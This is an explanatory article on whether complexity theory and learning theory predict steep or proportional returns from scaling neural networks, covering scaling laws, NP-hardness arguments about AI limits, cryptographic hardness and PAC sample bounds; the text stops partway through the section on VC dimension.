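# Whether theoretical computer science predicts steep or linear returns from scaling neural networks

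## What steep and linear returns mean

In machine learning, returns to scale are the gains in capability from training a larger neural network or using more data or compute. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, reports that OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train its language model GPT-3 as it had for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4.

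Anyone who forecasts AI needs to know how much capability the next multiple of scale will add. This matters especially for the prospect of AI systems that design better AI systems, where Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took the returns on reinvested cognitive work to be the key issue. Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computation can do and what resources it requires, seems a natural place to look for an answer. People have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some of that disagreement is about mathematics or evidence, but a surprising amount arises because people use the words "steep" and "linear" differently.

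### Two ambiguous words

The meaning of "steep" depends on which quantity is on the vertical axis. If capability is on the vertical axis and compute on the horizontal, a steep curve means that a little more compute brings a lot more capability, as in a sudden jump in ability. If the axes are swapped, a steep curve means that the compute needed for the next bit of capability is rising fast. Both graphs can show the same data, and a curve that is nearly flat on one is nearly vertical on the other. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, uses "steep" for algorithms whose difficulty rises quickly as their inputs grow. Forethought uses it for the compute that a given accuracy requires, and redraws a well-known scaling curve with compute on the vertical axis to make the rise visible.

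"Linear" is more ambiguous. In most of computer science it means "in proportion". Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, used it this way when he argued that most real-world problems "don't scale linearly", meaning that a problem twice as big takes more than twice the work. Many charts of AI progress, however, have a logarithmic axis for compute, so a straight line on them means that each equal gain in performance multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Forethought discusses a chart of this kind from OpenAI, which shows the accuracy of its o1 model on competition mathematics, and points out that the "linear gains" required exponentially growing resources. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* also uses "linear returns" for performance that rises evenly while the resources required multiply. Linear returns in this sense are a hard case, unlike linear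 scaling in Naam's sense. An online discussion, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, uses the word in a third way, calling the steps from 50 to 75 to 87.5 per cent accuracy "linear jumps" because each one halves the errors.

Even "diminishing returns" is ambiguous. It usually means that each additional unit of resources brings less improvement than the one before. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a two-sentence note on gwern.net, uses it to mean returns worse than the known trend predicts. Under that definition, each step of improvement could require a thousand times more resources than the last without counting as diminishing returns, as long as the trend held.

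A projection from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows how far one pair of numbers can stretch. A billion-dollar version of a certain model would pass about 80 per cent of a test, and a trillion-dollar version about 90 per cent. That is a thousand times the money for ten points. It is also half of the failures gone, and CSET allows that small improvements may "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities, in which case the ten points could matter a great deal. (Users had already beaten both pass rates by applying existing models more inventively, which is a separate warning about such projections.)

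Two precisely defined terms avoid most of the confusion. *Steep resource growth* means that each equal gain in capability needs a multiple of the resources the last one needed. *Proportional returns* mean that twice the resources give about twice the result. "Linear" is best kept for proportional returns unless the speaker names a log axis.

### Four shapes

Nearly all claims about scaling involve one of four kinds of curve. In the table, R is the resource (compute, data or model size), and k, a, b and α are constants.

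| Shape | Formula | Effect of ten times the resources | Where it looks straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | capability = kR | Ten times the capability | On ordinary axes |
| Power law | error = k/R^α | Error falls by the same factor each time | With both axes logarithmic |
| Logarithmic | capability = a + b log₁₀ R | Capability rises by the same amount, b, each time | With only the resource axis logarithmic |
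| Threshold | Near zero below some level of R, high above it | Very little, until one step brings most of the gain | Nowhere |

Power laws and logarithms are easy to confuse because under both, multiplying the resources by a fixed factor has a constant effect. Under a power law, it removes the same fraction of the error each time. If quadrupling the compute cuts a model's error rate from 40 per cent to 20, the next quadrupling cuts it to 10, which is half as many percentage points. Logarithmic returns add the same number of points each time, so a logarithmic trend in accuracy must eventually flatten on a test with a maximum score. Such a trend could in principle continue on an open-ended scale, and *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a claim of that kind about intelligence itself.

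The same model can also show returns of different shapes, depending on what is measured. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates a weak scaling hypothesis, on which error falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, on which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Someone can hold both, because the smooth curve describes average error and the jump describes performance on a particular task. Establishing one therefore doesn't establish anything about the other.

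### What goes into training

A language model learns by predicting text. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25% for the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. Training repeatedly adjusts numbers inside the network, called *parameters*, to reduce the loss.

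Counting the operations is straightforward. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter for each token that the model processes, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. This makes six operations per parameter per token, and for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens the total compute C is

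C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra computation that grows with the length of the preceding text. For large models with inputs of moderate length, this is a minor share of the total. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still uses the formula.

Training compute depends on N and D only through their product, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can choose a large model and little text or a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested that choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ operations. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute on four times as many parameters and roughly a fifth of the text, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks. The researchers concluded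 that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Under this rule, doubling the model also means doubling the text, which takes four times as much compute, so "twice the scale" is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies what doubled.

### The power law and the price of halving the error

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. Its general form is

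L(R) = E + A/R^α

Here L is the loss and R is the resource. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. The other term, A/R^α, is the *reducible loss*, which more resources can remove, and the *exponent* α sets how fast it shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues used a version with one such term for parameters and another for tokens, and interpreted E as the entropy, or inherent randomness, of natural text. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves without E, though they expected the loss to flatten out before it reached zero. The form also works for other measures of error. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to the rate at which models solve benchmark problems.

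Suppose a developer wants to halve the reducible error, A/R^α, by multiplying the resources R by a factor m. Then A/(mR)^α must equal half of A/R^α, so m^α = 2 and m = 2^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Resources needed to halve the error | Error left after ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 79% |
| 0.05 | About 1,000,000 times | 89% |

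CSET's projection belongs on the row for 0.1, if one counts failures and treats dollars as the resource. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which matches the bottom row. Halving the exponent squares the factor by which the resource must grow to achieve the same proportional reduction in error, so two forecasters who agree that a power law holds can make very different forecasts if they differ even slightly on α.

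Exponents for different resources are not interchangeable, because the same training runs can show steeper returns to data than to compute. If the error has one term that falls with parameters and another that falls with tokens, each with an exponent of 0.5, then halving both terms takes four times the parameters and four times the tokens. That requires sixteen times the compute, so the exponent for compute is only 0.25. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* derives the general formula, in which exponents β and γ for parameters and tokens combine into βγ/(β + γ) for compute when the developer divides the compute budget optimally.

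Halving the reducible error lowers the total loss by less than half. If the loss is 3 and the irreducible part, E, is 2, halving the reducible part brings the loss to 2.5, a fall of one sixth. Whether that counts as large progress depends on how useful that half-point reduction is, which the formula doesn't measure.

### Three bodies of theory

*Computational complexity theory* studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives multiplication as an easy case, because the school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. Factoring an n-digit number into primes is harder, and the best known method on ordinary computers takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 raised to the cube root of n. Theorists record growth in big-O notation, which keeps the fastest-growing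 term and drops constant multipliers, so 3n² and 500n² + n are both O(n²). They generally call an algorithm efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. This distinction has served well in practice, though Aaronson concedes that it is crude, since an algorithm that needs n^10000 steps is useless and one that needs 1.00000001ⁿ steps is fine for any ordinary n.

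Inverting these growth rates shows how much larger a problem an algorithm can handle with more compute. With a thousand times more compute, an n² algorithm can handle problems about 32 times larger, while a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle only about ten more items, whatever size it could handle before. Polynomial compute requirements therefore mean power-law returns in problem size, and exponential requirements mean logarithmic returns. A power-law exponent of 0.05 corresponds to compute that grows as the twentieth power, which is formally polynomial, but as Forethought remarks, computer scientists wouldn't normally call it tractable.

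P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can *check* in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. According to Aaronson, essentially all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, but this has not been proved. The best-known hardness results also concern the *worst case*, meaning the hardest input of each size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates the difference between worst-case and typical performance with two sorting algorithms. Merge sort has the better worst-case guarantee, but Quicksort is usually faster. Aaronson reports that most theorists expect some NP problems to be hard on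 average too, so the distinction weakens an argument from worst cases but does not refute it.

*Algorithmic information theory* measures the length of programs instead of their running time. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. Changing the programming language shifts the figure by no more than a fixed amount. The shortest program may take centuries to finish, and finding it may be harder still. The term "algorithmic complexity" can mean either Kolmogorov complexity or the running time of an algorithm. An argument shouldn't switch between the two, because a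 skill with a short description may still take a lot of computation to discover or use.

*Computational learning theory* asks how many examples, and how much computation, a learner needs in order to find a rule. Its basic model dates from Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 and goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees randomly drawn examples with the right answers attached, and knows that the true rule belongs to some set H of candidates. It may tolerate an error rate ε on new examples, and a probability δ that the sample was misleading and the whole effort fails. In Aaronson's statement of Valiant's theorem, any candidate that fits all the examples will probably be good enough once the number of examples m reaches

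m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of candidates. This m is a bound on the *sample complexity* of the task, the number of examples needed to learn it to the stated accuracy and confidence. Take rules that need up to 1,000 bits to write down, so that there are about 2^1000 of them, and allow 1 per cent for both ε and δ. The formula gives about 70,000 examples. Rules of 2,000 bits need about 139,000. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million costs only about 900 more examples, whereas halving ε doubles the bill, which is the top row of the halving table.

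This theorem gives proportional returns when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones and the true rule is among the candidates. It doesn't account for the computation needed to find a rule that fits the data. Aaronson stresses that this search can be intractable even when examples are plentiful.

Scaling curves for language models relate compute to error on text or on tests. None of the three theories relates exactly these quantities. Complexity theory relates compute to problem size, Kolmogorov complexity relates an object to the length of its description, and the PAC theorem relates the number of examples to error for a known set of candidate rules. Deriving a forecast from any of them requires an added premise about how capability corresponds to one of the theory's quantities. People choose different premises, which has led to four views.

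On the steep-cost view, advancing capability is like solving larger instances of hard problems, so each equal step takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. On the proportional view, advancing capability means giving a learner more material to absorb, so the data it needs grows roughly in line with the length of what it must learn. On the threshold view, abilities stay near zero until a model has enough resources and then appear quickly, regardless of how the average error changes. On the undecided view, the theorems are sound but leave the returns to scaling open, because their conditions do not match how developers train and use neural networks.

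## The argument that complexity theory predicts steep costs, and the reply that it does not apply

The best-known argument for steep costs starts from the fact that much useful work involves searching through combinations. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, a scheduler for a timetable without clashes, and a mathematician for a chain of steps from axioms to a theorem. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and for many such problems every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If intelligence consists largely of solving such problems, a machine with far more compute than its predecessor will solve only slightly larger ones.

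*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a post on LessWrong, gives wedding seating plans, exam timetables and packing a suitcase under a weight limit as everyday examples of hard problems. Someone with ten errands can do them in more than 3 million different orders, and someone with fifteen has more than a trillion to choose from. In their general form, these tasks are *NP-hard*, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of them in polynomial time.

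### How far extra compute goes

Suppose a solver has enough compute to solve problems up to size n, and that compute is then doubled. If the compute needed grows as n², the new limit m satisfies m² = 2n², so m is √2 times n, or about 1.41n. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the new limit satisfies 2ᵐ = 2 × 2ⁿ, so m is only n + 1.

| Cost grows as | Solvable size with twice the compute | Solvable size with a million times the compute |
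|---|---|---|
| n | 2n | 1,000,000n |
| n² | 1.41n | 1,000n |
| n³ | 1.26n | 100n |
| 2ⁿ | n + 1 | About n + 20 |

In the bottom row, extra compute only adds to the solvable size, and the addition matters less for larger problems. With a million times the compute, a solver that could handle 30 items can handle 50, but one that could handle 1,000 can handle only 1,020. Some methods gain even less, such as checking every possible round trip, where the same increase raises the limit from 20 cities to 24.

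The bottom row assumes that each additional item doubles the work. If each item instead adds 10 per cent, the growth is still exponential, but doubling the compute allows about seven more items and multiplying it by a million allows about 145 more. Knowing that a problem is exponential therefore isn't enough to tell how fast the work grows over practical sizes.

### Who makes the argument, and what they conclude from it

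Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, made the argument in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AI systems design better AI systems so quickly that a godlike intelligence appears almost at once. His main example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions-fold since the field began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. An exact simulation means solving the Schrödinger equation, which is intractable for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest and least accurate of these need compute that grows as N². Naam used the same growth rate, by analogy, to argue that a self-improving AI would gain less with each generation. Hertling (2014) praised both posts but offered a rebuttal in *the singularity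 is still closer than it appears*.

The exact and approximate methods in this example belong on different rows of the table. With a trillion times more compute, an N² method can handle systems a million times larger, while a method whose compute doubles with each added particle can handle only about 40 more particles. Returns in the N² case are therefore far from proportional, but more compute still allows much larger systems. Much of the difficulty that remains in chemistry must lie in getting accurate answers.

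Robert J. Marks's essay *Moore or Less*, published by Mind Matters, applies the exponential case directly to AI. If a computer needs a year to search every setting of 100,000 bits, a computer twice as fast can search 100,001 bits in a year, because it must run the old search once with the new bit at 0 and once with the new bit at 1. Forty doublings make the computer more than a trillion times faster but add only 40 bits. The arithmetic is right for exhaustive search, but Marks wrongly applies it to training deep neural networks as well. Training adjusts the parameters step by step instead of trying every setting, so doubling the compute lets a developer train twice as many parameters on the same text, whereas it adds only one bit to an exhaustive search. Marks's calculation doesn't show how much better the larger network will be.

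In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argued that people who can push back the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", because theorists have proved that some mathematical problems are permanently challenging or impossible for computers. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that he does expect AI to catch up with human intelligence, though he thinks this needs at least one more "miracle", the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it.

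*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016) gives the most careful version of the argument. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Complexity is one of his six reasons. Exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with an algorithm whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially, and no growth at all will help with *undecidable* problems, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI researchers get around many of them with *heuristics*, methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. He adds that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problem well, even approximately.

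Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This seems right, and it applies to much of the hardness argument. Even if no machine can do certain things, machines can still differ greatly on everything else. Yampolskiy had earlier written that if P and NP differ, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that more hardware, not higher intelligence, will improve those solutions. That remark fits the steep-cost view better.

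Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, by a former AI researcher at Facebook, uses the argument against fears of superintelligence. Its reasoning is that computer scientists can prove theorems about hardness but have no definition of intelligence that lets them do the same, and that hardness applies to every solver, however clever. The essay concludes that hard problems limit an artificial superintelligence just as they limit people. It is persuasive that hardness is the better-defined concept, but it doesn't follow that hardness determines what an AI system can achieve, because that depends on how often the system needs to solve a hard problem exactly.

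All of these arguments rely on theory, but chess offers some data. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the playing strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent. Strength rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially, so the returns were logarithmic. The post's author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it "very plausible" that designing better machines will show the same pattern, but offers no evidence from machine design.

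### From hard problems to weak AI

Most of these writers move quickly from the hardness of problems to a conclusion about AI. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the missing steps. His reconstruction, slightly shortened, is as follows.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents can.
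4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.

It would follow that AI will not change the world much. Branwen accepts that the argument is valid but thinks each of the first five premises is questionable or false.

The premises about the size of solvable problems concern computation, but those about rewards and consequences concern economics and competition, on which complexity theory has no bearing. A reply can therefore refute the conclusion that AI will have little effect without refuting the claim that larger problems require steeply more computation. Several of Branwen's replies are of this kind, so it matters which premise each one addresses.

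### Typical instances and special structure

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real instances are often much easier. A standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and to check programs and proofs. Branwen quotes a 2012 paper on automated planning in which a solver found a plan by satisfying a formula with 1.46 million variables and about 141 million clauses. Trying every combination would have been infeasible. Solvers succeed because one contradiction can rule out a vast number of combinations.

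The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a similar example. Branwen reports that researchers have exactly solved instances with up to 85,900 cities. The number of possible tours of 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits. A forecaster who assumed that every tour had to be checked would have put the limit at a couple of dozen cities.

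Complexity theorists have noticed the same gap. *could we have felt evidence for sdp p* (2014), a post on Richard Lipton's theory blog, gives the example of the Gröbner basis algorithm, which solves systems of polynomial equations. The general problem is complete for exponential space, a class believed to be far harder than NP, but people run the algorithm all the time. The post concludes that NP-hardness is a smaller practical obstacle than it may seem.

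However, these successes on particular instances don't guarantee success on others of the same size. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, gives several reasons why the instances that arise in real life tend to be manageable. They often have symmetries or other structure. People often aim only to do better than a competitor. They also abandon lines of thought that would lead to a hopeless search, usually without noticing. But he adds that explicitly asking for the optimal solution "often has a way of finding the hard instances for us".

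Science may succeed partly because the problems it studies have special structure. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf proved that an efficient general method for inferring the equations of a physical system from data would imply P = NP, according to Science News' *Computers' inability to find physical laws is a clue to math's relationship to reality*. Physicists have nevertheless found many such equations, and the three researchers suggest that nature is simpler than the general case. Aaronson attributes much of the success of mathematics to the choice of questions, which mostly arise within some explanatory framework and turn out to be answerable surprisingly often. Fermat's Last Theorem looked arbitrary until mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves in the 1980s, and a proof followed within about a decade. In his account, the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple rule for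 generating sequences of whole numbers, has few such connections and remains open.

This reply seriously weakens the hardness argument, because the NP-hardness of the general problem doesn't imply that the instances we face require a lot of computation. But the reply doesn't establish a slower growth rate. Structure might reduce the running time to n² for one task and leave it exponential for another, and usually we can only learn which from experience.

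### Approximate answers, changed problems and randomness

An approximate answer is enough for many purposes. Branwen reports that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Researchers can establish such a margin without knowing the best route by proving a lower limit on the length of any route and comparing their own with it. A delivery company would have little reason to pay for a route at most a twentieth of a per cent shorter.

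Approximation has limits, as Walsh argued, and they vary from problem to problem. The travelling salesman problem is relatively easy to approximate with ordinary distances on a map. If the legs can have any lengths, so that a detour may be far shorter than the direct route, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within even a thousand times the optimum unless P equals NP. Branwen acknowledges that the last fraction of a percentage point of accuracy can take enormous amounts of computation, and *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* warns that the work may grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises. Approximation therefore makes large problems tractable at moderate accuracy, but if capability is measured by the remaining error, the computation required may still rise steeply.

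Another way to deal with a hard problem is to replace it with an easier one. A self-driving car can use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to make up for weaker vision, and a warehouse owner can mark the floor so that robots can always locate themselves. In protein folding, one of Naam's examples, the exact physics is still intractable, but AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins from patterns in known sequences and structures, without simulating the physics. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that language models have a simple version of this option. A model that has to pack a suitcase optimally can recognise the type of problem and call a specialised solver instead of reasoning through the combinations in words.

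Randomness helps much less. A randomised algorithm makes some of its choices by chance and may occasionally give a wrong answer, but repeating it makes errors very rare. If a test misses a fault half the time, fifty independent runs will all miss it only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Branwen lists randomisation among the ways around hardness, but most theorists doubt that it can reduce an exponential running time to a polynomial one. The class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error is called BPP, and Aaronson believes that P = BPP about as strongly as he believes that P ≠ NP. If P = BPP, any problem that a fast randomised algorithm can solve also has a fast algorithm that uses no chance, though the randomised one may still be simpler and quicker in practice.

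Quantum computers, which both Branwen and Yampolskiy mention, could factor large numbers quickly. They should also be well suited to simulating quantum systems such as molecules, and this would weaken Naam's chemistry example. But Aaronson sees reason to think that even quantum computers could not solve NP-complete problems efficiently. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he describes the known quantum speedups for optimisation and machine learning as mostly "modest or specialized or speculative".

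### Constant factors and more resources

Because big-O notation drops constant multipliers, two solvers whose running times grow at the same rate can differ greatly in speed. According to Branwen, careful programming and specialised hardware can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold speedup multiplies the largest solvable input by ten if running time grows as n², but adds fewer than seven items if it grows as 2ⁿ. Branwen's remark that such gains allow inputs several times larger therefore holds for polynomial problems, but not for problems whose running time doubles with every item, where the hardness argument is strongest.

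Growth rates are a poor guide to performance at realistic sizes. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices has a better growth rate than the methods in common use, but programmers don't use it because its advantage appears only for matrices too large for modern hardware. *Reasons to care* (2013), a post on the blog Windows on Theory that defends the study of P and NP, accepts this point. It says that after a proof that P ≠ NP, the next task would be to estimate more precisely how many operations SAT needs at each input length. A forecaster would want the same kind of estimate for the tasks of interest, and a complexity class doesn't provide it.

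Aaronson calls it a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding" that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing human mathematicians. He sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary, and if P ≠ NP limits computers, it plausibly limits brains too. People have no general method for proving theorems either, and rely on heuristics from evolution and the history of mathematics. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Aaronson adds that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, because they would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than ours. P versus NP therefore gives no reason to expect AI progress to stop near the human level.

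Myhrvold's own examples illustrate this. He names chess and Go as games that machines already play at superhuman levels, and Branwen notes that their general versions are hard in just the way Myhrvold thought would protect mathematicians. The hardness results for Go also concern boards of unlimited size, not the real 19-by-19 board, which is another reason they set no limit on how well a machine can play. The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the general point that a hardness theorem rules out an efficient algorithm for arbitrary instances, but a particular instance may be solvable with a heuristic or by exploiting some regularity, or the solver may be able to avoid the problem altogether.

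Someone who can't solve a problem more cleverly can also buy more compute. Branwen objects that Naam's follow-up post holds computation fixed for each new unit of intelligence, when the computation used for each doubling of intelligence could instead rise steeply. Progress would then continue for as long as someone could supply the compute, and increases of thousands or millions of times may be available. This is a good reply to the claim that progress must stop, but it agrees with Naam about how much compute is needed, because the steep-cost view also predicts that equal gains will take ever more compute. Branwen and Naam disagree about whether anyone will pay for it and how much the gains would be worth.

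### Small advantages with large effects

Chess suggests why people might pay. Branwen compares the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with the program Komodo at 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. Treating this as the chance of winning each game, he calculates that Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. So the logarithmic returns in the Princeton data are compatible with a decisive advantage, because a few hundred rating points are enough to make a human opponent's chances negligible.

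Competition has this effect outside games too. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a major advantage from removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency in its planning. Small advantages can also compound over many decisions, and a developer can copy a successful AI system onto as many computers as it can afford. These considerations weaken the premises about rewards and consequences, but they don't reduce the resources needed for the next gain in skill.

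Branwen's comparison of animal brains has the same structure. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, and he finds it hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. He infers that each added neuron brought diminishing returns, yet the difference between humans and other animals was enough to transform the planet. The example shows that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences, but it can't establish a scaling curve because there is no agreed scale of intelligence across species. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, so the count alone doesn't determine the outcome.

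### Hardness that holds on average

Branwen concludes that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about the capabilities of people or AIs, and that anyone who wants to derive a limit must connect algorithmic performance to capability, and capability to results, in much more detail. In the comments, the author who wrote the LessWrong post on everyday NP-hard problems largely agreed with him, and claimed only that complexity is a "soft limit in some circumstances". *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, holding that complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI. That is too strong, and its author conceded in the comments that there are probably cryptographic algorithms that even a superintelligence could not break.

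Cryptography is an exception because it needs problems that are hard on average. A code would be useless if only its worst keys were hard to find. Aaronson thinks it is almost certainly possible to randomly generate SAT instances that are almost all hard, and notes that modern cryptography depends on an assumption of this kind. For some problems, theorists can link the average case to the worst case. One such problem is finding a point close to the origin in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Aaronson writes that the approximate version of this problem is as hard on average as it is in the worst case. Some newer codes, designed to withstand quantum computers, are based on lattice problems.

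None of this has a complete proof. Even a proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that Aaronson (2017) defended as reasonable, would not by itself show that typical instances are hard. The evidence for average-case hardness is substantial but weaker than a proof, and consists largely of many people's failed attempts to break these codes.

If the assumption holds, the bottom row of the table applies. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations. If each had tested one key, they would have covered every 79-bit key, and twice as many would have covered every 80-bit key. For a cipher without shortcuts, covering every 128-bit key would take more than 500 trillion times as many operations as training Chinchilla did. Better heuristics don't help, because the designer has chosen the instance to have no structure that a heuristic could use. Problems involving timetables, proteins or the theorems that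 interest mathematicians are not usually designed to be hard.

Even a binding limit on computation may not limit what an attacker can achieve. Branwen lists methods the US National Security Agency has used to get around encryption, including stealing keys, planting hardware bugs in computers being shipped to buyers, and exploiting software faults. He argues that the mathematical difficulty of a code is often among the least important factors in a system's security. If an attacker can't get around the encryption, returns to compute are logarithmic at best, because each extra bit in the key doubles the computation needed to find it. Practice on other keys wouldn't improve the odds either, since a randomly chosen key contains no pattern to learn.

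## The argument that learning theory predicts data needs in proportion to what must be learned

The argument for proportional returns starts from the fact that most of what people want AI systems to learn, unlike a randomly chosen key, follows patterns, and a pattern can be far shorter than the data it governs. A learner doesn't have to try every possible rule one by one, because each example counts against many wrong rules at once. The number of examples it needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the rule's description, which is much smaller than the number of possible rules.

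### How examples eliminate rules

The PAC formula for a finite set of candidates, m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), takes only a few lines to derive. Schapire and Bigham (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, give the steps in notes from a Princeton course. Call a candidate rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new examples. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner goes wrong only if some bad rule fits all m examples. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. The chance of going wrong is therefore at most

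|H| e^(−εm)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. At an error rate of 1 per cent, doubling the number of candidates requires about 69 more examples. Each extra bit in the rule's description therefore requires about 69 more examples, however long the description already is.

Schapire and Bigham point out that ln|H| is essentially the number of bits needed to write a rule down. Like Aaronson, they say that if the rule fits into a reasonable number of bits, the hard part of learning it is the computation.

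The number of bits can be impractically large. Suppose the learner allows every conceivable rule about n yes-or-no features. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each could have either answer, so writing down a rule takes 2ⁿ bits. With 30 features, that is more than a billion bits. Data needs are still proportional to what must be learned, but that is now a table of more than a billion separate answers. The argument therefore depends on some reason to exclude most conceivable rules, or at least to prefer some to others.

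### Counting patterns instead of rules

A neural network whose parameters can take any value can represent infinitely many rules, which makes ln|H| infinite. But some infinite sets of rules are easy to learn, such as the rules that divide the number line at a cutoff and call everything above it positive. There are infinitely many cutoffs, yet by Schapire and Bigham's bound for this case, (1/ε) ln(2/δ), about 530 examples are enough for an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

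The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how many patterns a set of rules can fit. A set of rules *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some rule in the set produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group that the set can shatter. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can give any single number either label, but no cutoff labels the lower of two numbers yes and the higher one no.

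If the set contains a perfect rule, the number of examples needed grows as

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

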